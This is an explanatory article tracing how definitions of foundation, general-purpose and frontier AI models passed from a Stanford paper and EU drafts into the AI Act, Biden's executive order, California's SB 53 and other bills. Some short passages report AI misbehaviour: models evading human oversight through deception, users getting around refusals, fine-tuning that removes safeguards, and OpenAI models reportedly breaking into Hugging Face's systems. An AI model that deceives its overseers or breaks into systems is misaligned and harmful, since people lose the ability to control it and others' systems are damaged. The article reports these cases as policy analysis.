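# How legal definitions of foundation and frontier AI models were copied from one jurisdiction to another

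## What a model definition does in a law, and how copying can be shown

A law on the most capable AI models specifies which models it covers in a definition clause. Two terms recur in these clauses, "foundation model" and "frontier model". A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot that drafts letters and writes code. A frontier model, in the laws of several US states, is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Legislators began writing definitions of this kind in 2023, when the European Parliament voted on its version of the EU's AI Act and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. California enacted SB 53 in 2025. New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois act use very similar wording, and members of Congress have put such language into federal bills.

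Some of the shared wording comes from a widely cited research paper, and drafters copied some from earlier legal texts. The source matters to a developer that hopes to use the same paperwork wherever the definition is the same. It also matters to anyone who finds a flaw in a definition and wants to know which other legal texts contain it.

### From definition to duty

A definition clause determines which models a law covers. Other provisions then impose duties on the company that trained a covered model or put it on the market.

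SB 53 is an example of a law whose definitions build on one another. Its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. "Foundation model" is the widest class, and "frontier model" narrows it by the amount of computation. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must also write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a court read "broad data set" so narrowly that a model was not a foundation model, training that model would not make a company a frontier developer,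 whatever its revenue.

The AI Act also has tiers. It uses the term "general-purpose AI model", where Parliament's draft used "foundation model". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of such models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source releases. If a model presents "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

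All these definitions concern models, not the products that firms build on them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the AI Act's recital, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A firm that puts a chat window on someone else's model therefore does not become the model's provider. A firm that fine-tunes the model, or trains it further to change its behaviour, usually does not either. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

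### The parts of a definition

Drafters have written these clauses using a fairly small set of elements. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues collect several of the main definitions, with commentary, for Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute. The examples below come from that collection and from SB 53.

| Part | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How varied or how large the data was | "trained on broad data" (Executive Order 14110) |
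| Generality | How wide the range of outputs or abilities is | "displays significant generality" (AI Act) |
| Adaptability | Whether others can turn the model to new uses | "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" (SB 53) |
| Size | The number of parameters, the values that training adjusts | "at least tens of billions of parameters" (Executive Order 14110) |
| Training compute | The number of operations used in training | More than 10^26 (SB 53) |
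| Dangerous abilities | What harm the model could help to cause | Making it much easier for non-experts to obtain biological weapons (Executive Order 14110) |
| Money | The developer's revenue, or in some bills its spending on training | More than $500 million a year (SB 53) |

The descriptive parts are hard to apply. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper from the summer in which Parliament voted, discusses this problem in an appendix. It suggests that data is "broad" if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. A general web crawl would meet that test, but a set of weather records would not. A model that only generates music has a much narrower range of uses than a language model, but the appendix sets no threshold for how wide the range must be. The paper suggests that a regulator might list model architectures or behaviours instead, and it calls for more work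 on a better definition.

A developer can look up parameters, operations and revenue, but it has to test for dangerous abilities, and it may get the results only after it has paid to train the model. This probably explains why so many drafters have combined a loose description of the kind of model with a numerical threshold, which rules out most of the models the law doesn't cover.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides model definitions differently, into six dimensions: scale, variety of tasks, unlabelled training data, use as a base for other systems, being advanced, and potential for high impact. None of these concerns the developer's finances. The paper treats frontier models as the subset of general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, and SB 53 also treats them as a subset of a broader class.

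### Training compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, and each adjustment takes additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations. Engineers mostly count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Commentators sometimes confuse FLOP with FLOPS, which means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of hardware.

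Legislators like the measure because developers know it and because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. The link is loose because better data and design also make models more capable.

Three thresholds matter in these laws.

- **10^23**, a one followed by 23 zeros, is the Commission's rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it also generates language, or images or video from text. It is typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by a research group that tracks AI development, put at least 324 models above it in May 2025.
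- **10^25** is a hundred times as much. Above it the AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring it into the systemic-risk tier. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at this level by about the middle of 2025, and could not rule out another 22.
- **10^26** is ten times as much again. It is the line in SB 53, and it appeared earlier in the reporting rules under Biden's order. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it was xAI's Grok-3, of February 2025, so when Biden signed the order no publicly known model had reached the figure. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80 across its scenarios.

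The numbers also differ in legal weight. A model above 10^23 may not be general-purpose, and one below it may be. The provider of a model above 10^25 can argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. SB 53 makes 10^26 part of the definition, and it gives developers no equivalent procedure for contesting a model's classification.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. When developers publish too little information, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, but this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, close enough to California's threshold that an error of that size could put the model on the wrong side.

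### What force each text has

The texts that supply and borrow these definitions differ greatly in legal force. The European Parliament adopted its definition of "foundation model" on 14 June 2023, as Amendment 168 to the Commission's proposal. The European Parliament (2024) published the amendments in the EU's Official Journal the following January. The vote set Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council, which represents the national governments. It did not bind companies, and the definition never became law.

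The AI Act that came out of those negotiations is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national legislation. The Commission's guidelines, including the 10^23 figure, show how it will enforce the Act but are not binding in the same way. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

An American executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It can direct agencies to act and use powers that Congress has already granted, and a later president can revoke it by signing another order. President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 this way on 20 January 2025.

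A bill has no legal force until it is enacted. SB 1047, the Californian predecessor of SB 53, passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 is a state statute that was enacted on 29 September 2025. It binds developers within California's jurisdiction, though Congress could preempt it.

A drafter can copy words from a vetoed bill or a revoked order as easily as from a statute in force. Parliament's draft and Biden's order have no force today, but drafters can still copy from them.

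### The common ancestor

Most of these definitions go back to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a paper by a large group at Stanford University (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). It introduced the term "foundation model" for "any model that is trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" and that "can be adapted (e.g., fine-tuned) to a wide range of downstream tasks". Self-supervision creates training exercises automatically from the data, for instance by hiding a word in a sentence and having the model predict it. Downstream tasks are what people later use the model for. The group considered "general-purpose model", which is close to the term the EU eventually chose, but rejected it because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting.

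The description soon came into general use. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) repeats it word for word, with credit, and *Frontier AI Regulation* mentions regulatory proposals that already relied on it in 2023. Two laws that both contain "broad data" and "a wide range of" tasks may therefore have drawn on the Stanford description without either copying the other.

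### Telling copying from coincidence

Copyright lawyers have long dealt with this problem, and *Proving Copying* (Balganesh and Menell, 2022) describes how American courts handle it. The best evidence is direct, usually an admission. Without it, courts infer copying from access to the earlier work together with similarity between the two. A defendant who arrived at the same words independently has not copied. Courts have traditionally required some similarity, but let strong evidence of access make up for weaker similarity and the reverse. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states stopped allowing this trade-off in 2020. Balganesh and Menell think the court misunderstood circumstantial evidence, because facts that prove little separately can prove a good deal together.

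Borrowing from another legislature is no infringement, but the factual question is the same. Access hardly helps to answer it, because drafters could read all the main earlier texts as public documents. The weight falls on similarity, and there the common ancestor has to come out of the reckoning. Evidence lawyers express the strength of a clue as a ratio:

P(shared phrase | the drafter used the earlier text) ÷ P(shared phrase | the drafter did not)

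The ratio is close to one for "broad data", because a drafter who had read the Stanford paper but never seen Parliament's amendments would quite likely have written the same thing. The ratio is much higher for a phrase that one legal text added to the Stanford description and a later one repeats. SB 53 has two such phrases.

| Text | On generality | On tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2021 | (nothing) | "downstream tasks" |
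| Parliament's definition, June 2023 | "generality of output" | "distinctive tasks" |
| AI Act, 2024 | "significant generality" | "distinct tasks" |
| SB 53, September 2025 | "generality of output" | "distinctive tasks" |

"Distinctive" is the stronger evidence of copying of the two. It means characteristic, but the context seems to call for "distinct", meaning different from one another, which is the word the final Act uses. Two drafters could each have made the same odd choice independently, but it is unlikely that both would also have used "generality of output" and put the elements in the same order.

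The two shared phrases are strong evidence that California's wording derives from Parliament's, but weaker evidence of how it reached California. California's drafters could have taken both phrases from a model bill or a think-tank glossary. An older document that both texts drew on would explain the match equally well. The phrases would also tend to be copied together, so they are not two fully independent pieces of evidence.

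Researchers have automated parts of such comparisons. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm to find similar passages in bills from US state legislatures. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, applied text comparison to AI bills, reasoning that bills often copy from other bills or from model legislation. For definitions this short, the result depends heavily on settings such as the number of consecutive words that must match. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts shared runs of five, eight and ten words in guidance for schools. SB 53's definition of "foundation model" shares four five-word runs with Parliament's definition, one with the Stanford description and none with the final Act's definition of a general-purpose model. It shares no eight-word runs with any of them. Such counts also don't show which text copied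 from the other, as *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* notes of its own counts.

The direction of copying has to be worked out from dates, because an enacted text cannot be the source of an earlier one. Lenhart and colleagues give the final AI Act's definition as the "lineage definition" of Executive Order 14110, but Biden signed the order in October 2023, before the EU's negotiators had settled the Act, so the lineage can only be one of ideas. They give the same lineage definition for SB 53, which the dates allow, but the word "distinctive" in SB 53 points to the European Parliament's draft instead.

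Shared mistakes and local details are even stronger evidence of copying. Editors of ancient manuscripts have long reasoned that copies with the same error share an origin, because scribes rarely make the same mistake independently. The legal equivalents are a misused word, a cross-reference to a section missing from the borrowing law, or a mention of an agency that exists only in another state. However, a careful borrower removes this evidence by correcting the mistake, and a drafter who works from two sources at once produces a text that can't be traced to only one.

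A drafter's explicit statement about where the wording came from would settle most cases, but drafters more often explain their purpose. Senator Scott Wiener, who carried SB 53, said he wanted to reach only a few well-resourced companies and the most advanced models. That explains the high threshold but not where the word "distinctive" came from. In their commentary on SB 53, Lenhart and colleagues trace the bill's definition of "foundation model" to the Stanford paper and call the generality wording "likely influenced" by the European debate, which is an informed outside judgement. In the statute's opening findings, the Legislature credits a state working group on frontier models with its policy principles but gives no source for the definitions.

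## The European definitions of 2023 and 2024 and their copies abroad

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no category for models. Lenhart and colleagues recount that when ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, EU lawmakers faced a technology with many purposes, while their draft law was built around narrow ones. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) describes a split between people who wanted to regulate only finished products and people who wanted to cover the whole production chain, including the models, which Genna compares to wholesale components in telecoms. Parliament chose to cover the whole chain in June 2023, so it needed a definition of the model itself.

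### Parliament's definition

Amendment 168 added a new point to the Act's list of definitions. In the text that the European Parliament published, a "foundation model" is an "AI system model" that meets three conditions:

- it "is trained on broad data at scale",
- it "is designed for generality of output", and
- it "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

"AI system model" looks like an editing slip. In recital 60e, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, Parliament called foundation models "AI models" and described AI systems as possible implementations of them. Someone probably changed "system" to "model" in the definition and forgot to delete the old word. Recital 60h has a similar slip, with "fundamental models" for "foundation models".

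Parliament's condition on training data comes from the Stanford paper, whose abstract uses the same phrase, "trained on broad data at scale". The paper's fuller definition mentions self-supervision, which Parliament left out. Recital 60e allows for other training methods, including supervised learning.

The Stanford definition has no equivalent to the condition on generality. This condition depends on what the developer meant to build, so a company could have argued that it designed a model for one job and did not expect its other abilities. Parliament knew that models can have such unexpected abilities, because recital 60e mentions tasks for which developers did not specifically train their models.

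Parliament kept the Stanford phrase on adaptability but replaced "downstream tasks" with "distinctive tasks". The recital still has "downstream tasks", so the drafters knew the original wording. Recital 60g excludes pre-trained models that are designed for a narrower set of applications and cannot be adapted to a wide range of tasks, on the grounds that they are easier to interpret and therefore less unpredictable. This reason is doubtful, since a neural network with a narrow use can be as hard to interpret as one with many uses.

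In Amendment 169, Parliament also defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that people can use in many applications for which it was not specifically designed. This almost reverses the emphasis of Amendment 168, which requires the developer to have aimed at generality.

In the recitals, Parliament said that providers of foundation models should assess and mitigate risks, check their data for bias, meet environmental standards and give documentation to the firms that built on their models. Providers that offered a model only as an online service should also cooperate with those firms for as long as the service ran. Parliament did not extend the general exemption for open-source components to foundation models. But it also did not class the models as "high risk", the category with the heaviest duties in the Commission's proposal.

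### Large training runs

Amendment 170 defined "large training runs" as the process of producing "a powerful AI model" with computing resources "above a very high threshold". Parliament gave no number and instead assigned a new AI Office to issue and update guidelines on the threshold. The office would also keep a record of known large training runs and report every year on how foundation models were developing.

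Parliament had therefore put the idea of a compute threshold into a legislative text about four months before Biden's executive order. But it used the threshold for monitoring, not for defining foundation models, and Amendment 170 gave no number that drafters abroad could copy.

### How "foundation model" became "general-purpose AI model"

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission argued over these models until the last days of the talks. In November 2023, according to Genna, France and Germany circulated an informal paper proposing a single category of foundation model, with companies regulating themselves. Parliament wanted binding duties. The Commission proposed two tiers. Genna thinks it probably took the idea from the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on the largest online platforms.

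The negotiators reached a political agreement based on two tiers in December 2023. Some governments remained unhappy, and because as few as four member states can block a Council decision, negotiations could have reopened for several weeks afterward. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, and Parliament followed on 13 March.

By then the definitions no longer used the term "foundation model". Genna notes that Parliament and the Council had been working with different legal definitions, which made it hard to measure how far apart they were. The new term, "general-purpose AI model", may have been a way to resolve this. Parliament already had "general purpose AI system" in its amendments, and Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues trace the same concept through the drafts that preceded the deal. The new term combines that familiar label with Parliament's idea of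 regulating models as well as systems.

The wording changed along with the name. The final definition is in Article 3(63), which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote in full.

| Element | Amendment 168, June 2023 | Article 3(63), 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "AI system model" | "AI model" |
| Training | "trained on broad data at scale" | "including where" training uses "a large amount of data" and "self-supervision at scale" |
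| Generality | "designed for generality of output" | "displays significant generality" |
| Tasks | "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" |
| Use in other products | (nothing) | "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" |
| Route to market | (nothing) | "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" |
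| Exclusion | (nothing) | Models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market |

The words "including where" make large-scale self-supervised training an example and no longer a condition, so a model trained some other way can still qualify. The developer's intention no longer matters either, because the definition now depends on what the model displays. The model must also perform many tasks competently, whereas Parliament's version required only that it be adaptable to them. This moves away from the Stanford idea of an unfinished base that needs further work.

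The final text nevertheless includes the phrase "self-supervision at scale", which is in the Stanford definition but not in Amendment 168. The negotiators, or whoever supplied their wording, must have taken the phrase from the Stanford paper or from another text derived from it.

Article 3 of the Act has "distinct", but recitals 98 and 99 both still refer to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". A later drafter could have taken "distinctive" from the enacted law, so the word is weaker evidence of copying from Amendment 168 than a comparison of the two definitions suggests. The phrase "generality of output" is better evidence.

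Fernandez Llorca and colleagues compared the earlier drafts and concluded that it was best to base the definition on general-purpose capabilities and measure these by standardised evaluation. The negotiators made capabilities the test but included no method of measuring them, and Article 3 does not indicate how many tasks are a wide range or how well a model must perform them.

### The tier for systemic risk

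A general-purpose model falls into the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51, the threshold for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities is 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law.

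A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing resources before they train, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation in advance and, if the estimate meets the threshold, to give notice before training ends.

A provider that contests the classification in its notification has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the upper tier's duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission has ruled out safety measures as an argument against the classification, because in its view a model with strong safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control.

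The Commission can designate a model even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and so falls outside the presumption. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. A provider whose model was designated on the annex criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

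Genna calls the definitions behind this tier close to tautological. A systemic risk is one specific to high-impact capabilities, and those are whatever capabilities the most advanced models have. He expects this to give the Commission enough discretion to conduct industrial policy by choosing which models count. The Commission has since confirmed that it does not read "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. The 10^25 threshold, however, stays fixed until someone changes it. As the best models improve, more providers above the threshold will have models well behind the leaders, and will therefore have a reasonable case for leaving the tier.

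The negotiators' definition of systemic risk also changed after the deal. In the version that Genna quotes from early 2024, a systemic risk has a significant impact on the market because of a model's reach "and" has actual or foreseeable negative effects. In the final Act, the impact can come from reach "or" from such effects, so a risk has to meet only one of the two requirements.

### How the Commission applies the definition

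The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines of July 2025 that Article 3 gives a company no simple way to tell whether it has made a general-purpose model. The Commission therefore added a two-part criterion of 10^23 operations and a suitable kind of output.

The number is a translation of recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. Compute combines the two quantities. Engineers often estimate it as:

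training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 floating-point operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. With two trillion tokens, the total is only about 10^22. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the definition covers many small models.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, the consultation paper also treated the criterion as a presumption that a provider would have to rebut. The final guidelines raised the threshold to 10^23 and call the criterion merely "indicative". The Commission explained that its examples of models below 10^23 came from academic groups and non-profit researchers, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover. The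 guidelines' passage on modified models still refers to 10^23 as the threshold at which a model is "presumed" to be general-purpose.

Modality, the kind of output a model produces, matters because the Commission regards language as the most general ability. A model that generates speech or text, including computer code, can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators have a narrower range, but the Commission includes them because their output is flexible enough to serve many tasks.

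The Commission illustrates the criterion and its exceptions with examples. A model trained on a broad range of internet text with 10^24 operations is likely to be general-purpose. A model trained with the same compute only to transcribe speech is not, although it generates text and is well above the threshold. The Commission also excludes models that only sharpen images or write songs. In six of its nine examples of models outside the definition, the two-part criterion alone would wrongly include the model, which is excluded because its abilities are narrow. The Commission deliberately chose difficult cases, so this proportion is a poor guide to ordinary ones. But the examples show that classification still depends heavily on Article 3's loose language.

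In the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, Stan Adams of the Wikimedia Foundation points out that the Commission never addressed what the vague word "competently" means. He also questions the assumption behind the word, since a model that does its tasks badly can cause harm too.

### Companies that modify another company's model

The Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its original provider does to it after the main training run. The one-third rule applies to other companies. A firm that adapts a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations becomes the provider of a new model once it uses more than 10^24 operations of its own.

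The firm often will not know the original model's training compute. If it cannot estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold: about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is in the systemic-risk tier, and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. The Commission made the test relative because further training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed threshold would have let firms change small models drastically without becoming providers.

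For an ordinary model, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the modified model is presumed to be in it too, and its provider takes on all of that tier's duties. The Commission concedes that few modifications may be large enough to meet the threshold at present. A firm that removes a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning would normally stay far below it, even though the change could greatly affect safety.

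### Changes in 2026

The definition's wording has not changed, but it has had more legal force since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers over model providers took effect. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests on 24 August.

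An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for a Chinese business outlet, describes these changes but mentions no change to the definition of a general-purpose model. In May 2026, the Commission's website still presented the July 2025 guidelines as current.

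The scope of the exclusion for research models is now debated. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later wrote that an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because they never released it. The guidelines give this some support, because their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. It is less clear whether that covers a model used only to develop other models.

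### American bills with the European wording

State legislators in the United States began borrowing the new definition before the AI Act was in force. Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024, a bill largely about discrimination by automated decision systems, followed Article 3 in defining a general-purpose AI model by its significant generality, its competent performance of a wide range of distinct tasks, and its ability to be integrated into other products. The drafters dropped the passage on self-supervision and kept the exclusion for research and prototyping. The Stanford paper cannot explain the match, because it has neither the generality test nor the competence requirement.

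Connecticut probably copied from the compromise text of early 2024, not the final Act. Its bill excludes models that a company has not yet released on the market. The compromise text, as Genna quotes it, has "release on the market", while the final Act has "placed on the market", the usual phrase in EU product law. The dates also fit, since Connecticut's Senate passed the bill in April 2024, before the Act appeared in the Official Journal in July. The state's House of Representatives never voted on the bill, after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. A second SB 2 passed the Senate in 2025 and also died in the House.

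Colorado's SB 24-205 had a nearly identical clause when its sponsors introduced it in April 2024. Borrowing from the AI Act's duties for providers, they would also have required developers of general-purpose models to keep a copyright policy and a summary of their training content. Legislators removed these provisions before the final vote, and the act that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 regulates high-risk systems without defining a general-purpose model.

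Virginia's HB 2094 got further with the definition intact. Both houses passed it in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March. The definition's wording seems to have reached Virginia through Connecticut. The EU text has "systems or applications" and "research, development or prototyping". Connecticut's drafters put both lists in alphabetical order, with applications before systems and research last, and Virginia's clause uses the same order. A drafter working directly from the EU text would have had little reason to alphabetize them.

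### Brazil's bill 2338/2023

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version defines a general-purpose AI system rather than a model. The system must be based on a model trained on large-scale databases, be able to perform a wide variety of distinct tasks, and be suitable for integration into various systems or applications. The task and integration requirements correspond closely to Article 3.

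The Brazilian clause also covers purposes for which the model was not specifically developed and trained. Article 3 has nothing similar, but recital 60e of Parliament's 2023 text has almost the same words: "including some for which they were not specifically developed and trained". Most likely, the Brazilian drafters combined the enacted definition with a recital that never became law, or used an intermediate text that had already combined them. The comparison is less exact than for the American bills because a change such as "distinctive" to "distinct" can easily disappear in translation into Portuguese.

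## The US executive order of 2023 and the texts that took over its wording

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, four and a half months after Parliament's vote. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains 33 definitions, including one of a "dual-use foundation model". Section 4.2(b) adds a compute threshold that determines which models companies must report to the government. Later drafters often took only one of the two. A 2023 bill in Congress reworked the definition without the threshold, and California's SB 1047 used only the threshold.

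### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Under section 3(k), a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets five conditions:

- it "is trained on broad data",
- it "generally uses self-supervision",
- it "contains at least tens of billions of parameters",
- it "is applicable across a wide range of contexts", and
- it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

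The order's wording on data and self-supervision comes from the Stanford description, directly or through another text. Parliament's definition is an unlikely source, because it does not mention self-supervision and the order does not use Parliament's phrases "generality of output" and "distinctive tasks". Both definitions appear to derive from the Stanford description.

The order's drafters added the conditions on size and danger. "Tens of billions" of parameters is an imprecise legal minimum, since lawyers could argue either way about whether a model with 12 billion meets it. The condition on danger distinguishes the order from the European definitions, which depend on how versatile a model is.

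The order gives three examples of serious risks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The words "such as" introduce the list, so other serious risks also count. The last example doesn't specify who must be evading control, so it covers a model that deceives its own developer and perhaps one that helps a company deceive its regulator.

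Under the last sentence of the definition, a model still qualifies if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities, so a company could not avoid the definition by training its chatbot to refuse questions about pathogens. This is sensible, because users often find ways around refusals, and someone who steals a model can retrain it. The European Commission later took a similar position on its systemic-risk tier.

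In the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society traces the term "dual-use" to the control of technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as nuclear power and virus engineering. He points out that the order covered disinformation, discrimination and effects on jobs in other passages, outside this definition. Rights and labour groups objected that the order's most concrete category of model concerned only national security. Singh recommends the definition for laws on catastrophic misuse but advises against it for laws mainly about consumer protection, privacy or work.

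### The reporting threshold in section 4.2(b)

Section 4.2 of the order required reports on planned training as well as finished models. It applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, their security measures and who held the model's weights (its trained parameters). They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour.

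The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger these reports, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations",
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, and
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

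A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, running at that speed, would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training runs are slower, because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum throughout.

Biological sequence data means strings such as the letters of DNA or the building blocks of a protein. The order does not explain why the threshold for models trained on such data is a thousand times lower. It is probably because specialised biological models are much smaller than chatbots but might still help someone design a pathogen.

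The order counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't leave part of the arithmetic out of the total by doing it in whole numbers. It also defines both kinds of operation to include an "assignment" (storing a value), whereas engineers' usual estimates count only additions and multiplications. SB 1047 copied the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" but not the order's definitions of the two kinds of operation.

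The definition and the reporting thresholds can cover different models. A model trained mainly on protein sequences hardly has "broad data" or a wide range of contexts, but it was reportable if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 4.5 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. If that model could help a novice make a weapon, it would meet the definition but fall far below the general threshold of 10^26. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order, so the general threshold initially applied only to future models.

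The 10^26-operation threshold was first reused in the order itself. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. By default, a model met this test if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the size described above. The test had no lower threshold for biological data and did not use the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

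### The definition in two congressional bills

Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo used the order's definition in a bill they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives within eight weeks, on 22 December 2023. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* would have required the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, to set standards for what developers disclose about their training data and models. Beyer introduced a new version, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, in March 2026. Legisletter's summary lists the bill as *H.R. 8094*.

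| Element | Executive Order 14110 | Bill of 2023 | Bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "dual-use foundation model" | "foundation model" | "foundation model" |
| Data | "trained on broad data" | Same | Same |
| Method | "generally uses self-supervision" | Same | Same |
| Parameters | "at least tens of billions" | "generally" at least 1,000,000,000 | As in 2023 |
| Range of uses | "applicable across a wide range of contexts" | Same | "generally applicable" in that way, or adaptable to many tasks, or capable of many outputs |
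| Generality | (nothing) | (nothing) | "designed for generality of output" |
| Serious risk | In the definition, with three examples | In the definition, without examples | Moved to the test for covered companies |
| Safeguards | Do not take a model out of the definition | Same | Same |
| 10^26 operations | Separate reporting threshold | (nothing) | In the test for covered companies |

The 2023 bill's drafters almost certainly copied from the order. They kept its five conditions in sequence, and their sentence on safeguards shares 13 consecutive words with the order's. The Stanford definition has no similar sentence.

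The proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act lowered the executive order's minimum from "tens of billions" of parameters to exactly one billion. It also loosened the requirement, since the order made its minimum a firm condition and the bill says only that a foundation model "generally" meets it. Recital 98 of the final EU AI Act also uses one billion, but that is too obvious a round number to indicate borrowing.

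The 2023 bill would have covered companies whose models produced more than 100,000 outputs a month or had more than 30,000 monthly users. It set no compute threshold, and mentioned training compute only among the facts that the FTC might require companies to disclose.

The borrowed definition suited this bill badly. Beyer and Eshoo were concerned with copyright and inaccurate or biased outputs, and their findings cite the picture agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. But they kept the order's condition on serious risk, and a model had to meet all five conditions. The bill would probably not have covered an image generator that threatened photographers' income but not national security. Singh advises against using the definition in this kind of law.

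The 2026 version fixes the mismatch by no longer requiring a foundation model to be dangerous. The risk clause is now one of four alternative tests for whether the bill covers a company, and it includes risks to consumer protection and civil rights. The other tests are more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, and training with more than 10^26 operations. The bill thus reunites the order's definition with its general compute threshold. The phrase "designed for generality of output" comes from the European line of drafting, most likely through California's SB 53.

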